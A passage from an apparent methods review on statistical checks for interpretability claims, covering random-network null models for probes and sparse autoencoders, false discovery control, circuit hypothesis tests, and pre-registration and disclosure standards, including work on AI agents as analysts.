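No such correction will remove the probe's accuracy, because that accuracy isn't due to chance. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment.

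To catch this mistake, the researchers propose a Monte Carlo test:

1. Compute a score for the trained network, T_obs, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Create B null networks with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each of them to get the scores T₁ to T_B.
4. Compute the p-value:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

When a trained network is compared with B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. With B = 100, the result is significant at the 5% level if at most four random networks match the trained one (5/101 = 0.0495).

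They applied the test to probes for three properties, with B = 100.

| Property | Model | Weights they randomized | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | All | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | All except the embeddings | Final layers |

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, so a researcher who used guessing as the baseline could have claimed success at any layer. The null result shows that the experiment couldn't separate what BERT learned from what a probe can get out of the words themselves, not that BERT lacks information about sentiment. In the third experiment, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, so much of the "world model" was present before the first layer.

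The researchers write that no dead-salmon artifacts can remain if the null networks are fully random, but a test at the 5% level will still let up to 5% of them through. The test also doesn't address non-identifiability. If two units, A and B, both copy the input and either can make the output 1, a circuit with only one of them could easily beat a random network. To distinguish a circuit with only B from the full mechanism, a researcher has to set A to 1 when the input is 0. The full network then outputs 1, while the circuit still outputs 0.

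### SAE features without learning

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of those models. For each SAE, they scored automatic descriptions of 100 features by having a language model check whether marked words fit each description.

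In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, though in the smallest models the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one. In a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the embeddings with fresh noise at every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent embedding, and the scores fell to near chance. This shows that a model can fail the test, and it suggests that the randomized models scored well because they preserved the identity of each word.

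In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the randomized models most features still responded to only one or a few. A feature for a single word is easy to describe accurately, even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues argue only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs find something extra in trained models, not that they find nothing extra.

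Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment by using a trained model and making part of the SAE random. In their "soft-frozen" version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on the accuracy of their descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The causal editing test measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a city without changing others.

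This is a weak null, however. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so ordinary SAEs do score higher than the stricter null on editing. But at one sparsity level, both scored 0.70 at predicting a concept from a single feature.

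### Searching thousands of features

If a researcher tests 32,000 SAE features at the 5% level and none of them is related to sentiment, about 1,600 will look significant. Bonferroni's correction would lower the p-value threshold to 0.0000016, but a test that strict would also miss many real features. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among the features selected.

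Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method creates a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about sentiment. A classifier trained on both sets gives each feature a statistic W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of very negative values gives an estimate of how many of the very positive ones are false. The threshold τ is the smallest value for which

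$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge\tau\}}\le 0.1$$

This selected 129 features, which means that at most 11 can have been equally far below zero.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because a feature can carry real information and still miss the threshold if a similar feature already supplies it. The guarantee also assumes that the researcher knows how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated the distribution with a Gaussian, which is a poor fit for features that are often exactly zero.

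Even a perfect correction shows only that a feature is associated with a behavior. Suppose two features always have the same value on natural prompts, and the model uses only the first. Both correlate equally well with the output, so we can only find out which one the model uses by ablating them, no matter how much data we collect from natural prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this.

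Guo and colleagues also give an example from Gemma-2-9B, in which a search with a false discovery rate correction selected 39 features for a task that includes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after the fact, but their broader results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for probe coefficients. The probe coefficients did worse than guessing, probably because the probe read only the last token and so predicted no change for features inactive there. Features selected by gradient also had larger average effects on held-out prompts than features selected by correlation.

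### Testing circuits against random circuits

A network with random weights is an awkward null model for a circuit, because it can't perform the task and so has no behavior for a circuit to reproduce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, mostly use random parts of the trained model instead. They start with three tests of an ideal circuit:

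- Preservation: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts (40% to 60% in their experiments).
- Localization: once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. An edge counts as unnecessary if it doesn't beat 90% of these random edges.

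They applied the tests to six published circuits, two of which were built into their networks by hand.

| Circuit | Preservation | Localization | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (built in) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Computing the share of "x" tokens (built in) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing variable names in code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
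| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing date ranges | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The preservation test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model and ignores by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is 3 above the full model's on half of the prompts and 3 below it on the rest would pass, while one that is 0.01 below on every prompt would fail. The IOI circuit's failure therefore doesn't show how far it is from the full model. A pass on either of the first two tests means only that the researchers found no significant evidence against the circuit, and passing is easier with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these two tests miss a bad circuit.

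The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the date circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Easier tests compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and date circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. This doesn't make the first two better circuits, because they have hundreds of edges and even a very large random circuit will usually miss some of those, whereas it can easily contain all of a small circuit. Still, all four are clearly better than arbitrary parts of the network.

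### Networks with known circuits

To test whether a discovery method gives the right answer, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. The tool Tracr produces such networks by compiling a short program into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero, unlike those of a network trained on data.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they replaced that component's activation with its value from another input, made the same replacement in the program, and penalized the network if the two outputs differed. Unassigned components could still contribute to the computation, so the researchers also replaced those components' activations and penalized any change in the output.

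The benchmark has 86 networks, one of which implements a simplified IOI circuit. On the 16 networks in the main comparison, ACDC distinguished circuit edges from other edges significantly better than three of the four other methods and about as well as the fourth, EAP-IG.

This ranking might not hold for ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues found that their training made the networks' gradients very small, which may have hurt gradient-based methods. Which components count as part of a circuit also depends on the intervention. Under mean ablation, only the planted components affected the output, but under zero ablation others did too. The networks are small, and each performs a single task, so a method that works on them might fail on a language model.

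Planted features serve the same purpose for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reconstructed the activations about equally well, explaining about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

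### What each method can borrow

The strongest checks available differ in what they leave open and in how much they cost.

| Claim about | Usual check | Strongest available check | What it leaves untested | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Faithfulness under one ablation | Faithfulness on new prompts under several ablations, compared with random circuits | Whether a different circuit would do as well | High: a new search for each specification and many test runs |
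| Probes | Held-out accuracy compared with guessing | The same layer search on randomized networks, then an intervention on the property | Whether the intervention also changed other properties | Low for the null networks, moderate for the intervention |
| SAE features | Accuracy of automatic descriptions | Ablation on held-out prompts, repeated with SAEs that have other seeds, sizes and penalties | Whether the features are the model's own units or just useful directions | High: about 12 GPU-hours for each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments |
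| Edits | Success on the edited prompt and rephrasings | The same edit in random layer ranges, scored on free generation, plus attempts to recover the old fact | Where the model stored the original fact | Moderate: a new set of edits for each range |

Resampling, held-out prompts, alternative specifications and comparisons with random sets of the same size can be used to check all four kinds of claim. The random sets can consist of edges, neurons, features or layers.

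Random-weight controls transfer less well between methods. They work for probes and SAE descriptions, which need only activations, but not for measures that depend on the model performing a task. For example, Heap and colleagues note that one standard SAE measure, the share of the model's performance that remains when SAE reconstructions replace its activations, makes sense only for a trained model. One solution is to randomize only the component the claim is about, as Makelov and colleagues did with an MLP block in GPT-2 small.

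Control tasks test whether a probe has memorized its labels. They have no direct equivalent for a circuit found by ablation, because ablation doesn't fit a classifier, but they would make sense for methods that train something during the search, such as distributed alignment search. Planted mechanisms are useful for every method, but each method needs a different kind. For example, a network with a known circuit can't be used to test whether a knowledge edit changed the right weights unless someone has also planted a fact in it.

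### Choices inside the checks

Researchers also have degrees of freedom in choosing robustness checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several possible null models, including random weights, shuffled labels, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. These test different claims. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem with the probe on the random BERT model, because that probe really could predict sentiment from the words. Rotating the activations can't reveal a problem with any ordinary linear probe, because the probe performs just as well once its weights are rotated to match. But rotation is a good null for claims about single neurons, since it mixes the neurons together and keeps all the information.

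Randomizing the embeddings or keeping them also changes what a significant result shows. If they are randomized, the result shows that the trained network as a whole adds something, whereas if they are kept, it shows that the later layers do, which is closer to what most claims about layers mean.

The choice of matched control can also affect whether a circuit passes a robustness check. A circuit easily outperforms random circuits with the same number of edges, because most of them leave out something essential. A stricter control would match the circuit's size, its layers and the average effect of its edges. But the match can be too strict. A control that shares most of the circuit's edges should perform about as well as the circuit, even if the claim about the circuit is true.

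The number of comparisons includes every layer, component and setting the researcher tried, not just those in the paper. In a model with 12 layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042. With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could pass, however good its probe. The researcher would need at least 239. Alternatively, the researcher could use the best layer's accuracy as the score and find the best layer in each null network as well. This accounts for the search over layers, and 20 null networks are enough for one test at the 5% level.

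Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a check either stricter or more lenient. In a search for features, each discovery supports the researcher's claim, so the correction makes the claim harder to establish. Shi and colleagues' minimality test looks for unnecessary edges, which count against a circuit, so the correction makes the test easier to pass. If a circuit has 1,000 edges, an edge counts as unnecessary only if its p-value is below 0.00005. The IOI and date circuits still failed.

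### Checks that share an assumption

Passing several checks is strong evidence only if the checks can fail separately. Suppose a false claim has a 20% chance of passing each of three independent checks. Its chance of passing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose all three rely on the same assumption, and in 10% of cases that assumption is wrong in a way that makes a false claim pass every check that relies on it. The chance of passing all three rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%. A fourth check that relies on the same assumption lowers this only to 10.1%, while an independent check with the same 20% pass rate lowers it to 2.1%.

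In circuit studies, researchers often use the same corrupted prompts to find a circuit, measure its faithfulness, resample it and test its edges. The checks all then miss whatever the corrupted prompts leave unchanged from the original prompts.

Shi and colleagues found a related problem when they removed circuits from GPT-2 small. When they replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or date circuit did more damage than replacing the activations of the entire model. This odd result disappeared when they used zeros instead. Changing the ablation once revealed that the result depended on the replacement values, which testing more random circuits or using a stricter significance level would not have done.

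## Pre-registration and disclosure standards

Researchers who have seen their results can choose checks that those results will pass. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this. Before seeing the data, researchers write down their hypotheses, analysis and rule for judging success, and they store a dated copy of this plan. They can still depart from it, but readers can compare the plan with the finished paper.

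In a registered report, a journal's reviewers judge the study plan before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers accept the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow it. This limits the choice of analysis and removes the journal's usual preference for positive results.

Pre-registration and disclosure standards are both rare in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI venues don't require pre-registration, and that workshops on it in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, drew few submissions. Most of the evidence on whether pre-registration works comes from psychology.

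### Evidence from psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would explain some of the gap. The rest probably comes from flexible analysis and from failed studies that were never published.

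Pre-registration without advance review seems to do less than registered reports. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, excluding registered reports. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but not fewer positive results or smaller effects. Two earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results in preregistered work (48% against 66%, and 64% against 79%), but both included registered reports.

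In their 2023 comparison, van den Akker and colleagues counted results differently for the two groups of studies. For preregistered studies, they counted results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. For studies that weren't preregistered, they counted every result that wasn't exploratory or a check on the method. The two percentages therefore don't measure quite the same thing, which could have hidden or reduced an effect.

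Plans may also have little effect because researchers often depart from them without mentioning it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues examined 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* in *Comparing dream to reality* (2021). In two studies the researchers followed their plans completely, and in one they disclosed every departure. In the other 24 there was at least one departure that they didn't fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12 studies). Claesen and colleagues left out another 11 plans, four because they couldn't identify a clear final version and seven because the plans lacked basic details such as the sample size or the analysis.

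Brain-recording studies are a closer match for interpretability, since they also involve long pipelines with many options at each step. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson's team searched for registered studies that used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Of the 385 they found, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those had followed their plans fully. Clayson thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes, and he doesn't suspect fraud. He admits that nobody really knows how much those changes affect the results.

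### A plan for one localization study

Suppose a researcher has run a pilot study of IOI in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads. The pilot suggests that a few heads in the last third of the network are necessary for choosing the right name. The researcher could test this with the following plan. The numbers are illustrative, but a real plan would need to specify the same quantities.

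| Choice | What the researcher freezes |
|---|---|
| Claim | A few heads, mostly in layers 17 to 24, are necessary for preferring the right name to the wrong one |
| Prompts | 20 sentence templates, with each name order equally often; the pilot used only templates 1 to 10 |
| Splits | 500 new prompts from templates 1 to 10 for selecting heads, and 500 from templates 11 to 20 for the final test |
| Intervention | Replace the heads' outputs at the last token with their values from a prompt with three unrelated names |
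| Metric | Logit difference |
| Aggregation | The total fall in the metric over all prompts, divided by its total in the intact model |
| Threshold rule | Keep each head that accounts for at least 3% by itself, up to a maximum of ten |
| Layer range | Search all 24 layers |
| Null | 999 random sets of other heads, with the same number in each layer |

The failure criterion needs the most care. In this plan, the claim fails unless

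1. at least three quarters of the selected heads are in layers 17 to 24,
2. removing all the selected heads together lowers the metric by at least 40% on the final test prompts, and
3. at most 49 of the 999 random sets do as much damage, which gives p ≤ (1 + 49)/(999 + 1) = 0.05.

The researcher also specifies when the test is inconclusive, for example if the intact model prefers the correct name on fewer than 90% of the test prompts.

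Searching all the layers matters because a search limited to the last third could find heads only there. The final test needs new templates because old sentences with new names would be too similar to the prompts the researcher has already studied.

The 40% requirement is the most likely to cause trouble. A claim that the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 small are necessary would fail it, because backup heads take over when those three are removed. A researcher without a plan could then remove the backups too, or measure only the three heads' direct contribution to the output, and report a success. Both experiments are reasonable, but they test different claims. A plan requires the researcher to report the original failure first.

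The plan should also cover a second replacement value, such as the average activation, and what the researcher will do if the two values give different results. For instance, the researcher could commit to naming the replacement value in the claim if the heads pass with only one.

Much of the study can stay exploratory. The researcher doesn't need to predict what the heads attend to, whether backup heads exist, or whether the result extends to other models. The paper can report findings on these questions under a separate heading.

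Researchers log any changes to the pre-registered plan. Suppose 30 of the test prompts turn out to contain a name that the model splits into two tokens, so the name has no single logit. The log entry would give the date, the decision to drop those prompts, the reason, and which results the researcher had already seen. It would also give the final result both without those prompts and with them, scoring the first token of each split name when they are included.

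A plan should also describe what the researcher tried in the pilot. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for behavioral experiments that use language models as participants. Researchers would report exact model versions, verbatim prompts, and the number of prompts and models they tried beforehand. In the IOI example, readers would want to know whether the researcher had compared four metrics in the pilot and registered the one that gave the clearest result.

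Vaccaro also allows plans with several stages, as long as they include the rules for moving between stages. For example, the researcher can specify in advance that the 3% threshold will drop to 2% if it selects no heads.

### Early trials in interpretability

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, listed for ICML 2026) presents a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and register it before generating the test data. They then intervene on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls. Finally, they test whether the claim holds in a new setting without retuning anything.

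Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network, and on a mechanism involving hidden dimensions that don't vary with the input. The registered predictions were about 300 new models. At the cutoff Bugaud had fixed in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the positive cases. Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses missed their registered thresholds.

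Because of the registration, Bugaud couldn't move the cutoff after seeing the 300 models or quietly relax the criteria for the 13 failures. Knowing that there were 15 candidates also helps in judging the result. If all of them had been false and each had independently had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least two would have passed 17% of the time. The evidence for the mechanism is much stronger, since all 393 interventions on it had the expected effect.

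This procedure suits claims about a population of models, because a researcher can train more of them. Someone studying GPT-2 small has only one model and has to use new prompts instead.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered predictions about how small language models gain and lose grammatical rules during training. One of their models learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" instead of "he". It got 94% of such test items right after 925 training steps but almost none by step 3,500, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule.

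They registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed and 12 failed. They left the other 8 unscored because the measurement or the intervention had failed a quality check that was also in the plan. For seven groups of predictions, they had named a falsifier, meaning a result that would count against the group's main claim. Two of the seven occurred:

- They had predicted that every model trained on web text would end with an accuracy below 0.5 on these test items. One ended at 0.770. Li and Sreedhar describe this as "just above" the limit, which is generous, but readers can judge for themselves because the limit was in the plan.
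- They had predicted that adding evidence for the rule to the web text would restore it. It didn't in any run that passed the checks, even at three times the density that sustains the rule in another set of texts.

The plan limited what they could claim. At one level of altered training text, the rule disappeared as they had predicted, but two unrelated abilities also got worse, so they didn't count this as a success. They made two ranking predictions from their theory of how much evidence a rule needs to survive, and both failed. They later found that a simpler way of counting the evidence fit the results better. Without a plan, they could have presented it as their original theory. Instead, they left it to be tested on 18 models they have trained but not yet examined.

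The registration also helps readers check the paper's own summary. Li and Sreedhar's main finding is that removing evidence destroys a rule but restoring the evidence doesn't bring it back. They describe their conclusions as "all registered in advance", but they had predicted that restoring the evidence would work, so the main finding was a surprise. A registered follow-up that changed the timing of the added evidence also failed to restore the rule, which makes the finding more convincing.

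Li and Sreedhar find that, in models that keep the rule, a single attention head in the last layer accounts for 75% to 90% of the preference for "she". This localization claim isn't among their registered predictions, and they correctly label the analysis exploratory. Mahale's grid of IOI specifications is closer to a registered localization study.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four numerical thresholds before analyzing a two-layer transformer that tracks matching brackets. One threshold required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of patching each component. The planned prediction method, which used gradients at a single point, gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, and the correlations rose above 0.9995.

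Integrated gradients reproduce the measured effect by mathematical necessity, apart from a small numerical error, so this apparent success doesn't show that anyone understood the model. The threshold was still 0.99, but the test could no longer fail when applied to the original model, as McCann acknowledges. A plan therefore has to specify how to compute a number as well as how high it must be.

The only substantive test on the original model concerned its behavior, and McCann openly reports that the model missed the threshold for it by a factor of 1.74. The paper is less reliable about deviations from the original plan. It mentions "one deviation", a change to how training penalized large weights, but also describes replacing the prediction method and the planned reference model.

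### What a time-stamp can prove

Li and Sreedhar kept their plan in their own code repository and released it with the paper. The repository contains dated versions of the plan, but Git, the usual software for tracking versions, takes its dates from the author's computer, and authors can rewrite the history before publishing it. Claesen and colleagues applied a stricter standard, accepting a plan only if a third party stored a permanent, read-only, time-stamped and public copy and it was clear which version was final. Uploading a plan to a public registry takes little effort and removes the doubt about the date.

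Even an independent time-stamp proves only that the plan existed on a certain day, and the researchers could have already run the experiments by then. Li and Sreedhar's models took about 36 GPU-hours in total to train, so a dishonest team could run a similar study over a weekend, write predictions to match the results and then register them. The 12 failed predictions are good evidence that Li and Sreedhar didn't do this, since a team that knew the results would have had little reason to register so many wrong predictions.

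When a model is already public, researchers can't prove that they registered their predictions before looking at it. Some of Li and Sreedhar's predictions, for example, concerned Pythia, whose training checkpoints anyone could already download. A more convincing test would use something that doesn't exist when the researchers register the plan, such as a model that another group hasn't released yet. Alternatively, another group could write the test prompts and keep them secret until the plan is public.

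### Objections

Pre-registration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. Vaccaro makes this point in reply to an objection many interpretability researchers would raise, that most of their work is exploration. They often don't know what kind of mechanism they are looking for until they have run dozens of experiments, so a plan written on the first day would soon be useless. In the IOI plan above, the researcher avoids this problem by registering only the final test, after the pilot. The extra work of registration makes sense for a claim that other people will build on, but much less for a first look at a new behavior.

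Vaccaro quotes economists who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but argues that cheap experiments make registration more important because researchers can easily search through many specifications until one works. Low costs also make it easier to search before registering, which a registry can't detect. The template's questions about the pilot depend on honest answers, but they are still useful because most researchers who let their results guide their analysis choices aren't cheating and would answer truthfully if asked how many metrics they had tried.

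A more basic problem is that a registered plan can be as arbitrary as any other specification. If zero ablation and mean ablation lead to different circuits, registering zero ablation doesn't make its circuit the right one. Vaccaro illustrates this with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number just mentioned. Across 2,430 specifications, the results for language models ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse.

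Vaccaro suggests registering all the specifications, together with a rule for combining the results. This answers the objection but requires more analyses. A researcher who can't run them all could register two or three options for each of the choices most likely to matter, such as the metric and the replacement value, and commit to reporting every combination.

Researchers can also game a plan by keeping it vague or by choosing thresholds they know they will pass. Reviewers of a registered report may catch this because they see the plan before there are any results. For other papers, reviewers can check whether the plan describes a realistic result that would have counted as failure. If it doesn't, the registration adds very little.

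Shared code lets anyone rerun the final analysis, and some machine-learning researchers think that sharing it is enough. Vaccaro points out that this code doesn't include the versions the researchers tried and dropped. Other people could test alternative specifications themselves, but reviewers rarely have the time.

### AI agents as analysts

AI agents make it much easier to try many specifications. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents carry out 4,946 complete analyses of three datasets from social science and software research. Each agent received a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and made every other choice itself. The agents used four language models and five sets of instructions, which ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for support.

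Agents given the same data and hypothesis often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. The rate at which they found support differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most skeptical and the most encouraging instructions, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs for faulty methods, including 57% of those with the most encouraging instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

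That gap is an extreme case, because few researchers would tell an agent to fish for results. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The realistic danger is that a researcher will keep asking for another attempt until the agent finds something.

Agents now analyze circuits as well. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component of a known circuit does. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component, so it may have considered 14 to 23 hypotheses before settling on one, although some were probably repeats.

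On six circuit tasks from published papers, the agent's explanations were competitive with those of human researchers. Some of its agreement with the published findings may come from memory, since the model showed signs of having memorized them for at least one task. A remembered explanation isn't a blind prediction, so a registered test of such an agent would need a circuit that nobody has described yet. The human explanations weren't always reliable either. One paper had labeled an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in ordinary text that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

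Agents' transcripts can record every hypothesis and experiment, whereas human analysts forget the metrics they tried and abandoned. Bertran and colleagues want authors to publish the prompts they gave their agents along with the full range of results. For circuit studies, publishing the transcripts would be even better, because readers could count the attempts.

Bertran and colleagues also used agents to test how complete the description of a published analysis was. They gave the agents one human team's description of how it had tested soccer referees for racial bias, and let them make the choices it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so those choices had little effect on the result. Someone could run the same test on the methods section of a circuit paper. If the agents found very different circuits, the section would need more detail.

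### Lighter standards

Some standards demand less than pre-registration, and they constrain different choices.

| Standard | What it constrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Every choice that the plan specifies | Choices made during the pilot |
| Registered report | The same choices, and the decision to publish | Choices made during the pilot |
| Registered multiverse | Which specifications the researcher reports | Which options enter the grid |
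| Minimum agreement between specifications (filability) | Claims that depend on one specification | Which options enter the grid, and how vague the claim is |
| Minimum overlap between resampled circuits, such as 0.8 | Claims that depend on the sample of prompts | The metric, the intervention and the threshold |
| Required null model | The baseline for calling a result a success | Which null model to use |
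| Published code, prompts and transcripts | Leaving out specifications that the researcher tried | All the analysis choices |
| Section on assumptions | The wording of the claim | All the analysis choices |
| Continuous review | Nothing in advance | Every choice, though critics can challenge it later |

Lin and Liu propose that any paper making a causal claim include a section listing its identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which the evidence would support the claim. For activation patching, one such condition is that the patch doesn't activate a backup circuit. The abstract would also have to state whether the claim is causal and what strategy supports it. For each main assumption, the paper would include a test, an analysis of what follows if the assumption is wrong, or a description of what would count against it.

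To show that this is necessary, Lin and Liu audited 30 interpretability papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they could hardly have found such a section in the main text. An audit of ten papers did search the main texts and also found none, but it used a single coder and papers that Lin and Liu had picked deliberately, so it is at best suggestive about the field as a whole.

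The audit's other results are less reliable. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but it could equally mean that abstracts are too short to show what a paper discloses. They also counted the papers that offered a score such as faithfulness as causal support without discussing the assumptions behind it, and got 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders.

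One of Lin and Liu's examples is also unfair. They write that Wang and colleagues "never engaged with" the possibility of parallel pathways in the IOI circuit, but the Wang paper discusses both backup heads and parallel circuits. A required section might have made that discussion easier to find.

Lin and Liu recognize that such sections could become boilerplate. An author can write "we assume that patching does not activate other pathways" in every paper without checking it. The most valuable part of the proposal is therefore the requirement to test an assumption, or at least to describe what would refute it.

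Lan and colleagues would rather improve what happens after publication. They propose a public platform for continuous review, where researchers could post replications, failed attempts and criticisms too small for a paper of their own. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and revise them as methods change. Software would track which claims depend on which assumptions and warn people following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false.

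Their motivating case is a dispute about how networks learn group composition. A group is a collection of operations, such as all the ways of shuffling five cards, in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. The network is given two shuffles and must output the single shuffle equivalent to them. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that networks do this by representing the shuffles as matrices and multiplying them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues concluded that networks instead use cosets, which are subsets derived from a smaller group inside the larger one. A third team later found that both accounts were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly.

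Pre-registration probably wouldn't have prevented this dispute. Each team could have registered its own method, followed the plan exactly and reached the same conclusion. A section on assumptions might have helped a little, if it had led the teams to spell out what their methods could and couldn't distinguish. A new study that examined both explanations together settled the matter, and it was an ordinary paper. The case is therefore better evidence that the field needs follow-up studies than that it needs a new platform. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would depend on active users, and they haven't recruited any yet.
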